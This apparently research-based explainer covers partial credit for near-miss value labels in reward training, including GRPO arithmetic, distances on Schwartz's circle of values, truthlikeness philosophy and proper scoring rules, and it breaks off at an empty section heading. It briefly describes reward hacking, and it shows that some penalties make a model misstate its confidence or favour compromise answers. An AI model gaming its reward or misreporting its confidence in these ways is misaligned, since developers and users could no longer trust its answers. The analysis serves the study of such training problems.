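# Partial credit for near-miss value judgments in reward signals

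## What does a reward signal do with a value judgment that is nearly right?

Partial credit is reward for an answer that is wrong but close to right. Developers have to decide whether to give it when they train an AI model to make value judgments, which say which value is at stake in a text or a choice, or how far something accords with a value. Some values are similar and others are opposites, so one wrong answer can seem much further from right than another.

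Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Beyond Independent Labels*, trained a classifier on texts that annotators had labeled using a list of 19 values from the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. One sentence is about allied countries that should "remain united in maintaining and increasing sanctions pressure". Annotators labeled it "Power: resources", meaning power through control of material and social resources, but the classifier labeled it "Power: dominance", meaning power through control over people. This is a near miss, a wrong answer that names a value closely related to the right one. "Universalism: concern", a commitment to equality, justice and protection for everyone, would be a distant error, a wrong answer that names an unrelated or opposed value. The classifier made that sort of error on a different sentence, about the retirement age for women.

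The usual reward in current training is binary. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) defines it as 1 if the model's answer matches the known right answer and 0 if it does not, so both wrong answers to the sanctions sentence earn 0. A graded reward can take values in between, and could give the near miss 0.5, say, and the distant error 0.

Yeste and Rosso report an average score of about 0.29 out of 1 across the 19 values for their classifier, and 0.24 for a much larger language model prompted with the definitions. Wrong answers are common in training on a task this hard, so how the training process handles them matters a good deal.

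### How a reward changes a model

A label is the name an annotator gives an item, here "Power: resources". The policy is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over answers. Given the sanctions sentence, a policy might answer "Power: dominance" half the time, and "Power: resources" and "Universalism: concern" a quarter of the time each. (A real policy would leave some probability for the other 16 values.) In reinforcement learning, the policy produces answers, and each one gets a numerical score called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable, so the right answer affects training only through the reward.

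The reward can come from a simple rule if someone has already written down the right answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI did this for mathematics and programming in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), where a program checks the final result. Many tasks have no such answer key, so developers use a reward model, which is trained on human judgments to score another model's outputs during training. In the standard method, which Lambert (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers start with a language model that can follow instructions, collect human preferences between responses, and train a reward model on those preferences. They then sample new responses and score them with the reward model. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the reward model is trained to match the comparisons people made, so that people don't have to score every new answer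 themselves.

Reward models carry the risk of reward hacking, in which the policy finds answers that score well without being good. For that reason, DeepSeek-AI did not use learned reward models for its reasoning tasks, though it still used them for helpfulness and safety. It trained its safety reward model on 106,000 prompts whose responses were labeled either "safe" or "unsafe", with no label for a near miss.

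For the sanctions sentence a rule is enough, since an annotation exists. The choice between binary and graded reward arises on either route.

### One training step

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind many of the experiments on graded reward. The policy answers each prompt several times (64 times in *DeepSeekMath*, 16 in *DeepSeek-R1*), and GRPO compares each answer's reward with a baseline, the group's average reward. PPO, an older method, needs a second model, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the baseline.

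How much better an answer did than the baseline is its advantage. For answer number i in the group,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

where rᵢ is the answer's own reward. The division by the standard deviation, a measure of spread, only rescales the numbers. Suppose the policy described above answers the sanctions sentence eight times, and the answers come out in exactly the expected proportions. Under a binary reward the average is 2/8, or 0.25, and the standard deviation is 0.43.

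| Answer | Times given | Reward | Reward minus average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power: resources | 2 | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| Power: dominance | 4 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| Universalism: concern | 2 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The algorithm then raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one, with larger changes for advantages further from zero. To keep each step small, it caps how far one update can shift an answer's probability and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model. The cycle then repeats with new prompts. The first model in *DeepSeek-R1* went through 10,400 such steps.

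The near miss and the distant error get the same advantage, −0.58, for each answer. But the policy gave "Power: dominance" four times and "Universalism: concern" twice, so the near miss is pushed down twice as much in total. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) derive the same relation for a simplified policy in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, in which the pressure on an answer is its advantage multiplied by its current probability. A binary reward thus pushes hardest against whichever mistake the model makes most often. If that mistake is the near miss, some people will think this is exactly what training should do.

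The push also applies to everything the model wrote before its answer. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, prove that when the reward comes only at the end, GRPO gives every word of a response the same advantage. Suppose a response correctly observes that the sentence is about power, then picks the wrong kind of power. Training makes the correct observation less probable along with the wrong label, to the same degree as the reasoning that led another response to "Universalism: concern".

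When a group contains no right answer, every reward is 0, so the average and every advantage are 0 too. Mishra and colleagues point out that such a prompt contributes nothing to training, and neither does one that the model always gets right. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) similarly notes that a group contributes less when most of its answers share a score, however many are wrong. Groups with no right answer can be common. If the policy gives the right label a probability of 5%, a group of 16 answers contains no right one about 44% of the time. Such a group could still contribute to training under a graded reward if it contained both near misses and distant errors. If all 16 answers were near misses, every advantage would be 0 under either reward.

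Partial credit changes the advantages in the table. Enough of it can raise the near miss above the average, so that training makes it more probable.

### Four things called "graded"

Researchers use "graded", "soft" and "partial" for at least four different quantities, so readers can easily mistake a result about one for a result about another.

- The distance between labels: on the circle in which Schwartz's theory arranges the 19 values, "Power: dominance" is one step from "Power: resources", and "Universalism: concern" is nine steps away, the most the circle allows.
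- The share of people who chose a label: of ten annotators, six might pick "Power: resources" for the sanctions sentence, three "Security: societal" (safety and stability in the wider society) and one "Power: dominance".
- The strength of a preference between two responses: a judge who compares two written explanations of the sentence might find the first slightly better, or far better.
- The model's stated confidence: the model answers "Power: resources" and adds that it is 70% sure.

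Distances, shares and strengths of preference each need their own data and method. Distances require a map of the labels, which a theory can supply before any annotation. Shares require several annotators per item. Developers use strengths of preference to train reward models, but not always as grades. For the helpfulness reward model in *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI used them to filter the data. It had another of its models score each pair of responses four times, averaged the results, and kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 1.

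To account for confidence, Damani and colleagues start with the binary reward and subtract the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). A right answer at 70% confidence earns 1 − 0.3², or 0.91, and a wrong one earns 0 − 0.7², or −0.49. The reward varies with confidence but still treats each label as simply right or wrong, so the wrong answers "Power: dominance" and "Universalism: concern" both earn −0.49 if the model states 70% confidence in each.

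The quantities can also rank wrong answers differently. By distance, the best wrong answer to the sanctions sentence is "Power: dominance". By the invented shares above, it is "Security: societal", which lies three steps away on the circle but had three supporters to one for "Power: dominance". A developer who wants to give partial credit has to decide which of the two should earn it. Preferences can add a third ranking, because a judge may well prefer a careful explanation that ends in "Power: dominance" to a careless one that ends in "Power: resources". Disagreement of this kind is not unusual for values, and Yeste and Rosso note that which value people find in a text depends on the annotator and the context.

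### Why people disagree about partial credit

The argument for partial credit is that a reward which treats all errors alike discards information. *OmniVerifier-C1* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this for a system that checks whether generated images match their descriptions. It breaks a description into sub-questions (is there a dog, is it to the left of the chair) and treats the number satisfied as an image's true quality. It then measures how often a reward correctly ranks two images of unequal quality. The share of satisfied sub-questions always ranks them correctly, while a binary reward does so only when one of the two images is perfect and otherwise gives a tie.

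The same calculation works for the sanctions sentence. The right label ranks above the near miss, which ranks above the distant error, and pairs of answers are drawn from the policy in the example. A binary reward orders 60% of the unequal pairs correctly and ties the other 40%, which are all the pairs of a near miss with a distant error. The graded reward orders all of them correctly, but only because the calculation assumes that its grades are the true quality. That assumption is fair for images, where sub-questions can be counted, but a value label has no parts to count. "Power: dominance" shares a word with "Power: resources", but that doesn't mean it is half of the right answer.

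Recognizing emotions in speech is closer to judging values. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *EMO-RL*, object that a 1-or-0 reward ignores how emotions relate to one another, and they give credit for a wrong emotion that is close to the right one on a psychological wheel of emotions. *TASE* (2025), which concerns language tasks with checkable answers, adds that a model whose answers are close but always score 0 gets no guidance on how to improve.

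The argument against partial credit is that a model learns what it is rewarded for, and partial credit rewards the wrong value. If someone wants to count how often politicians appeal to control over people, every "Power: dominance" that should have been "Power: resources" makes the count wrong, even though the two values are neighbors. Partial credit may also hinder training. If the near miss is easy to reach and already earns some reward, the policy may settle on it and produce the right answer too rarely to learn it. Shang and colleagues saw this in some of their experiments on instruction following, where a response had to satisfy two constraints and earned half the reward for meeting one. In others, partial credit did no harm, and they conclude that it is neither good nor bad in general. Li and colleagues seem to have found merit in the arguments for and against, since their credit for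 neighboring emotions shrinks from full strength to zero during training.

A more serious worry is that the reward could rank a wrong answer above a right one. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) describes how this happens in multi-step reasoning. An attempt that passes many milestones but never reaches the goal can receive more reward than one that reaches the goal by another path. The paper proposes crediting any attempt that reaches the goal with all the milestones.

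A single value label is safer in this respect. As long as the near miss earns less than 1, "Power: resources" still earns the most reward for the sanctions sentence, though training may not get the model to choose it. This holds only if one label is right. When annotators are split, a label that few of them chose can earn the most credit on average because it is close to several that others chose.

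## What makes one value closer to another, and does closeness make an error smaller?

To give partial credit for a near miss, a developer needs a label distance, a number for how far apart two labels are. One source is the theory of basic values that Schwartz first published in 1992. Schwartz defined values as goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and guide the life of a person or group. The original theory had ten values. A 2012 revision has 19 and splits Power, for example, into "Power: dominance" and "Power: resources".

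On the theory's circle, neighbors have compatible motives, and values on opposite sides are in tension, as control over people is with equality for everyone. These are the positions that Yeste and Rosso use:

| Part of the circle | Positions and values |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | 0 Self-direction: thought; 1 Self-direction: action; 2 Stimulation |
| Bridge | 3 Hedonism |
| Self-enhancement | 4 Achievement; 5 Power: dominance; 6 Power: resources |
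| Bridge | 7 Face (one's public image) |
| Conservation | 8 Security: personal; 9 Security: societal; 10 Tradition; 11 Conformity: rules; 12 Conformity: interpersonal |
| Bridge | 13 Humility |
| Self-transcendence | 14 Benevolence: dependability; 15 Benevolence: caring; 16 Universalism: concern; 17 Universalism: nature; 18 Universalism: tolerance |

After position 18 the circle closes, so "Universalism: tolerance" is next to "Self-direction: thought". Yeste and Rosso, who wanted a distance they could use in training, space the values equally and count steps along the shorter way round. For values at positions i and j,

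d = (2/19) × min(|i − j|, 19 − |i − j|)

In the sanctions sentence, the right label, "Power: resources", is at position 6. The near miss, "Power: dominance", is at position 5, one step away, so d is 2/19, or about 0.11. "Universalism: concern", at position 16, is nine steps away by the shorter route, so d is 18/19, or about 0.95. No distance reaches 1, because no value on a circle of 19 has an exact opposite.

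Distance still has to be converted into credit, and simply using 1 − d seems too generous. The near miss would earn 0.89 and the distant error 0.05, which looks sensible, but a wrong answer picked at random, which is five steps away on average, would earn 0.47. Yeste and Rosso define closeness more strictly, treating values as neighbors only up to two steps apart and as opposites from eight steps.

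### How good is the evidence for the circle?

Schwartz built the circle from questionnaires. People who say one value matters to them tend to say the same of its neighbors, and less often of the values opposite it. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values?*, report that the original theory drew on 9,140 students and teachers in 20 countries, and the 19-value version on 6,059 people in 10 countries. Yeste and Rosso also cite later work by Schwartz and Jan Cieciuch in 49 cultural groups.

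All of this concerns what people find important in their own lives. Judging the values in a text is a different task, and two values that go together in people's lives could still be easy to tell apart in a sentence. Yeste and Rosso's classifier allows a rough check, because it should confuse neighboring values more often than distant ones if neighbors are hard to tell apart in text. It did, but only slightly, with a correlation of −0.14 between two labels' distance and how often the classifier confused them.

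Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Value Faces*, looked for the circle in everyday conversation. They collected 79 chat logs from 18 people and split the logs into 5,869 stretches of conversation. For each stretch, a language model rated from 1 to 5 how strongly the person expressed each of the ten original values, or recorded no evidence. Koo and colleagues then removed differences in how high each participant's ratings were overall and correlated the ratings for every pair of values.

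| Steps apart on the ten-value circle | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.03 | −0.10 | −0.17 |

The correlation falls at every step, as the theory predicts. Some of that may come from the model, because Koo and colleagues prompted it to act as an assistant specialized in Schwartz's theory. A model trained on descriptions of the circle could reproduce it in its ratings. No human annotators checked the ratings because the chats were private. But before showing participants any results, the researchers asked them in which relationships they expressed more of a given value. Excluding neutral answers, participants agreed with the system about the direction 71% of the time. This supports the ratings, but it doesn't test whether values are arranged in a circle.

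Even at face value, the correlations give limited support to partial credit. The average for neighboring values, 0.26, means that one value's rating accounts for about 7% of the variation in its neighbor's. The pairs also vary widely. Tradition and Conformity correlate at 0.61, and Self-Direction and Stimulation at 0.50, but the six weakest of the ten pairs average only about 0.1. Equal spacing gives all ten pairs the same distance, though Yeste and Rosso acknowledge that it is one reasonable choice among several. The ten-value theory has only one Power value, so the study can't show whether "Power: dominance" is close to "Power: resources".

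The circle has also changed between versions. In the ten-value version, Tradition is between Conformity and Benevolence. In the 19-value version, it is between Conformity and Security, and the nearest kind of Benevolence is four steps away. A developer who switched versions would change which wrong answers earn partial credit without learning anything new about the texts.

A correlation between two values is no evidence that one can substitute for the other. Height and weight are correlated, but a person's weight is not a nearly right answer to a question about their height. Koo and colleagues measured how often two values are strong in the same conversation. When both are present, the complete answer names both. Partial credit is for cases where only one is present and the model names the other.

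The better argument for partial credit comes from the theory itself. In a passage that Epstein and colleagues quote, Schwartz and two coauthors compare the circle of values to "the circular continuum of colors" and deny that the values are separate motivations. If they are right, the border between two neighboring values is like the border between blue and green, and some near misses are only disagreements about where to draw it. One of Yeste and Rosso's examples seems to be such a disagreement. A speaker wants the countries of a region to join the EU eventually, subject to conditions. Annotators chose "Conformity: interpersonal" (avoiding upsetting or harming other people). One of the classifier's answers was the neighboring value "Conformity: rules" (complying with rules and formal obligations), and many readers would agree with it.

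### Other ways to measure distance

A hierarchy is the most obvious alternative, and Schwartz's values have one. Epstein and colleagues describe a tree that splits the values first into outcomes for oneself and outcomes for others, then into the four main groups in the table above, and finally into the 19 values. The distance between two values is how far up the tree one has to go to find a branch they share. Epstein and colleagues used this tree to collect labels for posts on X. Annotators started at the top and went down only the branches they had marked as present, so one judgment at the top could rule out many values.

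The tree and the circle can disagree badly about which values are close. Suppose the right label for the sentence "People must be free to hold opinions that others find offensive" is "Universalism: tolerance". On the circle, "Self-direction: thought" is one step away (a distance of 0.11) and "Tradition" is eight steps away (0.84). In the tree, tolerance and "Tradition" are both under outcomes for others, while "Self-direction: thought" is under outcomes for oneself. So a developer who used the tree would give more credit for "Tradition" than for "Self-direction: thought", and one who used the circle would give less. The circle seems right here, since the sentence is at least partly about freedom of thought and has little to do with tradition. The two disagree because a tree has to cut the circle somewhere, and values on either side of a cut end up far apart in the tree, however similar they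 are.

Developers can also derive distances from labeled data. As a comparison for the circle, Yeste and Rosso divided the number of sentences with both of two labels by the number with at least one, and subtracted the result from 1. If 100 sentences had one label, 100 had another and 10 of these had both, the distance would be 1 − 10/190, or about 0.95. In their training data, only 11% of the sentences that express any value express more than one, so most pairs come out far apart. A deeper problem is that labels that occur together aren't always similar, and similar labels don't always occur together. A debate about a wealth tax may well bring up "Power: resources" and "Universalism: concern" because they conflict, while an annotator who sees two almost identical labels may pick only one.

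An embedding model offers an easy substitute. It turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. A developer can compare the definitions of any set of values this way, including a set with no psychological theory behind it. But embedding models learn largely from the contexts in which words appear, and opposites such as "hot" and "cold" often appear in the same contexts. Two opposed values may therefore get similar lists, and a distant error could be treated as a near miss.

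Finally, experts can write down in a table how bad each confusion would be. With 19 values and 18 wrong answers for each, they would have to fill in 342 entries, which is a lot of work. But they can score mistaking A for B differently from mistaking B for A, while the circle, the tree, co-occurrence and the usual embedding comparisons all give the same distance in both directions.

### Is a near miss closer to the truth?

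Even after a developer has chosen a distance measure, a closer wrong answer isn't necessarily a smaller error. Philosophers have debated a version of this problem since the early 1960s. They call the closeness of a false answer to the truth "truthlikeness." *Truthlikeness* (2001), by Graham Oddie and Gustavo Cevolani in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, begins with the number of planets in the solar system, which is eight. Nine and nine billion are both wrong, but nine seems much closer.

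Karl Popper thought that even our best scientific theories are likely to be false. If so, science can make progress only if some false theories are closer to the truth than others. Popper tried to define this closeness by comparing the true and false consequences of each theory. In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, on his definition, no false theory is ever closer to the truth than another. A binary reward likewise never ranks one wrong answer above another.

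Tichý proposed counting mistakes about basic features instead. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. A forecast of cold, rainy and windy has one mistake, and a forecast of cold, dry and still has three, so the first is closer. Miller objected that the count depends on the language. He calls weather "minnesotan" if it is hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "arizonan" if it is hot and windy or cold and still. Anyone who knows whether it is hot, minnesotan and arizonan can work out whether it is rainy and windy, so the new words can describe all the same weather. The actual weather is hot, minnesotan and arizonan.

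| Forecast | Mistakes about hot, rainy, windy | Mistakes about hot, minnesotan, arizonan |
|---|---|---|
| Cold, rainy, windy | 1 | 3 |
| Cold, dry, still | 3 | 1 |

The order has reversed, though neither the weather nor the forecasts have changed. Someone who grew up with Miller's words could call "rainy" artificial for the same reason we might call "minnesotan" artificial. We build "minnesotan" out of "hot" and "rainy", and they could define "rainy" as weather that is either hot and minnesotan or cold and not minnesotan.

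Oddie and Cevolani discuss two replies. The first is that some properties are more natural than others, and that science can find out which. Schwartz's surveys give this reply some support in the case of values, because they are evidence about how people's priorities group together, though not about how readers interpret texts. The second, from Tichý, is that the two languages don't describe the same possibilities, since what a possibility is depends partly on which others are near it. Oddie and Cevolani doubt that this is enough. Two groups of forecasters could look at the same evidence, and one would be close to the truth and the other far from it merely because of the words they use. To avoid that, they think, a defender of truthlikeness has to hold that some ways of describing the world really are better than others.

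Miller's objection matters in practice for value judgments, because the circle and the tree describe the same 19 values but rank wrong answers differently. A developer who uses the circle to assign partial credit therefore needs to justify that choice, since it affects how close an answer is judged to be.

Background knowledge can also upset the ranking. Mărginean (2026), in *Epistemic Vindication, Truthlikeness and Credence*, imagines a house of able-bodied people with 90 legs between them. A guess of 91 is numerically closer than 94, but 94 is the better guess, because 91 would need someone with an odd number of legs. Mărginean concludes that no single formula fits all our intuitions about closeness, even when the answers are just numbers. Something similar can happen with values. Suppose the sentence "Women should own half of the country's land" is labelled "Power: resources". The closest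 wrong answers on the circle are "Power: dominance" and "Face". "Universalism: concern" is nine steps away, but it is a far more sensible reading of the sentence than either.

### Should a measure of accuracy reward closeness?

Oddie also has an argument about degrees of belief. The Brier score, a common measure of their accuracy, adds up the squared gaps between how strongly someone believes each possibility and its truth value (1 if true, 0 if false), so lower scores are better. It is proper, meaning that people expect to do best by keeping the beliefs they have. In its plain form it ignores closeness, so someone certain of nine planets gets the same score as someone certain of nine billion.

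In a 2019 paper, Oddie argued that no proper measure can do justice to closeness. His argument relies on a principle called proximity. According to this principle, for any set of possible answers, certainty in the one closest to the truth must be at least as accurate as belief spread over the whole set. Oddie showed that, given weak assumptions, no proper measure can satisfy proximity.

Schoenfield (2022), in *Accuracy and Verisimilitude*, replies that proximity is too strong a requirement. Suppose a solar system has three planets. One person is certain that there are four, and another is split evenly between two and four. Both have put all their belief one planet away from the truth. Proximity therefore rules out any measure that scores the second person better, as the Brier score does (1.5 against 2, where lower is better). Schoenfield finds that result acceptable, because one can value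 both closeness and hedging, and argues that the principle should only say that closeness improves the score when other things are equal.

Proper measures can meet this weaker demand if they give extra weight to the right propositions, such as "there are at least six" in the planets example. If there are eight planets, someone certain there are seven is wrong about only one of these propositions, "at least eight". Someone certain there is only one planet is wrong about seven of them, from "at least two" to "at least eight".

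The same device works on Schwartz's circle. The circle has 19 runs of nine consecutive values, and we can ask of each run whether it contains the right value. If the right value is "Power: resources", choosing "Power: dominance" gets two of these 19 questions wrong, and choosing "Universalism: concern" gets 18 wrong. These shares, 2/19 and 18/19, equal the distances from the formula. In this sense a value label does have parts that we can count, and the near miss gets 17 of 19 right. But the questions come from the circle, so this won't persuade anyone who doubts the circle. Schoenfield similarly concedes that how strongly we feel about closeness goes with how much we care about getting the chosen propositions right.

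The solution has limits. Schoenfield describes cases in which a person who puts more belief in the closer possibilities still gets the worse score, because the measure also rewards spreading belief evenly among certain falsehoods. Mărginean prefers to set the weights after the truth is known, and to block Oddie's proof by scoring only mutually exclusive answers. That would suit a reward with an answer key, where the developer knows the right label before scoring. But Schoenfield is persuaded by earlier arguments against weights that depend on the truth.

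The dispute matters most for partial credit when a model states probabilities. Developers can still rank single answers by closeness despite Oddie's result. But the result suggests that rewarding closeness and rewarding honest probabilities are separate aims, so a developer can't assume one score will serve both equally well.

### What a mistake costs

For the most part, these philosophers deliberately set practical consequences aside. Carl Hempel, whom Oddie and Cevolani quote, wanted the value of accepting a scientific hypothesis to be independent of any practical benefit from applying it. A developer is in a different position, because a reward is meant to change what a model does, and people will act on the model's answers.

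Confusing two neighboring values can do more harm than confusing two distant ones. Suppose a support service uses a model to sort messages by what the writer cares about, and someone writes, "I can't let anyone at home find out." The writer may fear humiliation, which is "Face", or may fear for their safety, which is "Security: personal". These values are neighbors on the circle, with a distance of 0.11, but if the model answers "Face" and the writer is in danger, the service may fail to help someone who needs it urgently. A film recommendation service's model might mistake a love of pleasure ("Hedonism") for a wish not to upset others ("Conformity: interpersonal"). Those values are nine steps apart, but the worst outcome is a film the user doesn't enjoy.

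The errors in the support service are also asymmetric. If the model answers "Security: personal" and the writer is only embarrassed, a member of staff spends a few minutes on a needless check. Suppose missing a danger has a loss of 10 and a needless check has a loss of 1, and let p be the probability that the writer is in danger. The expected loss is 10p for answering "Face" and 1 − p for answering "Security: personal", so the safer answer is better whenever p is above 1/11, or about 9%. With the circular distance as the loss, both errors have a loss of 0.11 and the threshold rises to 50%, as it would with any symmetric distance.

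Defenders of distance-based credit can reply that developers often don't know how people will use a model. Schoenfield argues that measures of the kind described above reward exactly what matters in practice when we don't know which decisions we will face. That condition fits a general-purpose model that labels texts for thousands of users fairly well, but it fits the support service poorly, because the decision and its consequences are known in advance.

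Another reply is to separate judging from deciding. The model would report how likely each value is, and each user would decide how serious each kind of error is. The support service would check every message with more than a 9% chance of danger, while a historian sorting old speeches would take the most likely label. This is the cleanest solution in principle, but it needs probabilities that users can trust, and a reward for naming one label doesn't require the model to report any.

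The remaining option is for the reward to penalize each error according to its severity, using the experts' table. Experts who agree about what the values mean may still disagree about severity, and a table made for the support service would be wrong for the historian.

Binary reward isn't a safe choice either, because it treats all 342 errors as equally bad, which is plainly false in the support service. The argument from consequences therefore counts against binary reward as well as against using the circle as a stand-in for how bad each error is. A developer who knows about only a few dangerous confusions could start with credit based on the circle and change the credit for those confusions by hand, for example by giving none for "Face" when the right answer is "Security: personal".

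## What answers do different partial-credit formulas teach a model to give?

After choosing a label distance, a developer needs a formula that turns it into a reward or penalty. Two formulas that use the same distances can have different best responses, meaning the answers with the best expected score. The differences are largest when annotators disagree.

In a hypothetical example, annotators rate how far the sentence "At our weddings, the bride's father still gives her away" accords with tradition, using three ordered labels: A (against tradition), B (neither for nor against) and C (for tradition). Of these annotators, 45% hear a complaint and choose A, 45% hear pride and choose C, and 10% choose B.

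### Graded reward for a single answer

Suppose the policy names one label, and the developer compares it with a randomly picked annotator's label. An exact match earns 1, an adjacent label earns 0.6, and anything else earns 0.

| Answer | Expected binary reward | Expected graded reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.45 + 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.51 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.6 = 0.64 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.45 + 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.51 |

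Under the graded reward, the model learns to answer B, a compromise answer that earns the most expected partial credit although only one annotator in ten chose it. Under the binary reward, B would have the lowest expected reward of the three answers.

The same thing can happen in a dataset with only one annotation per sentence. Such a dataset would contain many sentences like this one, some labeled A and some C. The policy can't predict which kind of annotator labeled a given sentence, so over many sentences its average rewards are the same as before.

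How much adjacent credit does it take? If c is the credit for an adjacent label, A earns 0.45 + 0.10c and B earns 0.10 + 0.90c. The two are equal when 0.80c = 0.35, so the break-even credit is 0.4375. Below that the best answer is A or C, and above it the best answer is B. The break-even point moves with the split:

| Split over A, B, C | Break-even credit |
|---|---|
| 50/0/50 | 0.50 |
| 45/10/45 | 0.44 |
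| 40/20/40 | 0.33 |
| 35/30/35 | 0.13 |
| 60/10/30 | 0.63 |

In the top row, nobody chose B, but an adjacent credit of 0.6 would still make it the best answer. In the bottom row, a clear majority chose A, and a credit of 0.6 is slightly too low to make B the better answer. A developer can therefore rule out compromise answers in general only by setting the credit so low that it hardly counts as partial credit.

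A policy can also vary its answers, for example by saying A 45% of the time, B 10% and C 45%. Its expected reward is then the average of the rewards for A, B and C (0.51, 0.64 and 0.51), weighted by how often it gives each answer. This average is highest, at 0.64, when the policy always says B.

Binary reward doesn't preserve the split among annotators either. A and C tie at 0.45, so a policy that always says A earns as much as one that alternates between them. With a 46/10/44 split, the best policy would always say A. Adding a reward for accurate confidence doesn't change this. Damani and colleagues prove that under their reward, the best answer is still the one most likely to be right. To convey that annotators are split, the model has to state probabilities.

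### Penalties that ignore distance

A classifier produces a probability for each label, and a language model can write out a probability for each one too. Damani and colleagues think scoring every possible answer is generally impractical when there are very many, but a list of three or 19 labels is short enough to score in full.

The usual training penalty for probabilities is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the right label. If the model gives A a probability of 25% and the annotator chose A, the penalty is −ln 0.25, or 1.39. The average cross-entropy over the annotators of the wedding sentence is lowest, at 0.95, when the model states exactly 45/10/45. If it states 100% for A, the penalty is infinite for every annotator who chose another label, which is more than half of them.

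Like the Brier score, cross-entropy is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that an honest answer gets a better expected score than any other. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea of proper scoring to Brier, who designed his score in 1950 so that a dishonest forecaster could not "play" it.

The Brier score and cross-entropy both ignore closeness. Suppose the right label is A, and B is closer to A than C is. A model that puts all its probability on B has a Brier score of (0 − 1)² + (1 − 0)² + (0 − 0)² = 2, and a model that puts it all on C also scores 2. *Performance Metrics for Probabilistic Ordinal Classifiers* (Galdran, 2023) gives a less extreme case for medical images graded by severity. If the image belongs to the lowest grade, the predictions 25/75/0 and 25/0/75 have the same Brier score and the same cross-entropy,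 although a doctor who acted on 25/0/75 might treat a healthy patient as severely ill.

### Soft labels that spread by distance

One way to bring in distance is to change the target and keep cross-entropy. Díaz and Marathe (2019), in *Soft Labels for Ordinal Regression*, replace the single right label with a soft label, a target that spreads probability over several labels. If t is the right label, the target for label i is

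yᵢ = exp(−φ(t, i)) / Σₖ exp(−φ(t, k))

where φ is any measure of how bad it is to mistake t for i. With φ as the number of steps between labels, A becomes the target 67/24/9, B becomes 21/58/21 and C becomes 9/24/67. The penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the target. A model that is completely sure of A therefore does best by stating 67/24/9, which isn't what it believes.

For the wedding sentence, the best response is the average of the three targets weighted by the annotators' choices, which is 36/28/36. This raises the probability of B from 10% to 28%, but A and C are still more likely. Each split of annotators produces a different average, so anyone who knows the formula can undo the distortion and recover 45/10/45 from 36/28/36.

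*Exploring Ordinality in Text Classification* (2024) makes the amount of smoothing adjustable by multiplying the distance by a number β before taking the exponential. A large β puts nearly all the probability on the original label, and β = 0 gives every label the same probability. In the wedding example, B becomes the most likely label only when β falls below about 0.23. Few developers would smooth that heavily, since the target for A is then roughly 41/33/26.

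Other stages can still produce the compromise answer. To get a single answer from the probabilities, Díaz and Marathe mention taking either the most likely label or the average rank. If A, B and C have ranks 1, 2 and 3, the average rank for 45/10/45 is 2, which is B. The compromise can also be in the labels before training. In one of their datasets, at least five people graded each photograph for quality, and the label is the median grade. The median of 45/10/45 is also B.

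Yeste and Rosso use a version of distance smoothing on the circle of 19 values. Their classifier gives each value a separate yes-or-no probability, so the targets don't have to add up to 1. The target for a value at distance d from the right one is exp(−d²/τ), where τ sets the amount of smoothing. They describe this as giving nearby values "a small amount of soft supervision", but even with the smallest τ they tried, 0.1, the near miss "Power: dominance" gets a target of 0.90 for the sanctions sentence. Training therefore pushes the classifier to report both kinds of power with high probability. With the largest τ, 1.0, the distant error "Universalism: concern" gets a target of 0.41.

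### A penalty equal to the expected distance

It may seem more direct to leave the label alone and penalize each bit of probability in proportion to its distance from the truth:

penalty = Σⱼ pⱼ × distance(j, truth)

where pⱼ is the probability the model gives to label j. This is a simple case of the earth mover's distance, which treats probabilities as heaps of earth and measures the least work needed to turn one arrangement into another, counting work as the amount moved times the distance. Hou, Yu and Samaras (2016), in *Squared Earth Mover's Distance-based Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks*, point out that with a single right label all the earth has to go there, which leaves the sum above.

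This penalty is not proper. Suppose there are only two labels, one step apart, and the model believes that the first has a 60% chance of being right. If it states 60/40, its expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. If it states 100/0, the expected penalty is only 0.40, so the model does better by claiming to be certain when it isn't. This happens because the penalty is linear in the probabilities. Its expected value is again a weighted average, which is lowest when all the weight is on the label with the lowest expected distance. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, make the same criticism of the linear score, which equals the probability a forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred and so encourages her to exaggerate the probabilities of the outcomes she thinks most likely.

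In the wedding example, B has an expected distance of 0.90 steps from a random annotator's choice, while A and C each have 1.00. The best response is therefore 0/100/0, with a penalty of 0.90, while the honest 45/10/45 gets a penalty of 0.99. This again favors the compromise answer, for the same reason as before. The penalty is linear in the stated percentages, and a graded reward for single answers is linear in how often the policy gives each answer, so training on either should produce the same behavior.

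Training doesn't always reach the theoretical best response. When Hou and colleagues used the expected distance as the only penalty, their networks drifted towards giving every label the same probability, so they added a modified form of the expected distance to cross-entropy instead. Yeste and Rosso add the expected distance to their ordinary penalty with a weight between 0.01 and 0.2. Weights this small barely distort the best response. If the penalty for the wedding sentence is cross-entropy plus 0.2 times the expected distance, the best probability for B is 10.2% instead of 10%.

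### The ranked probability score

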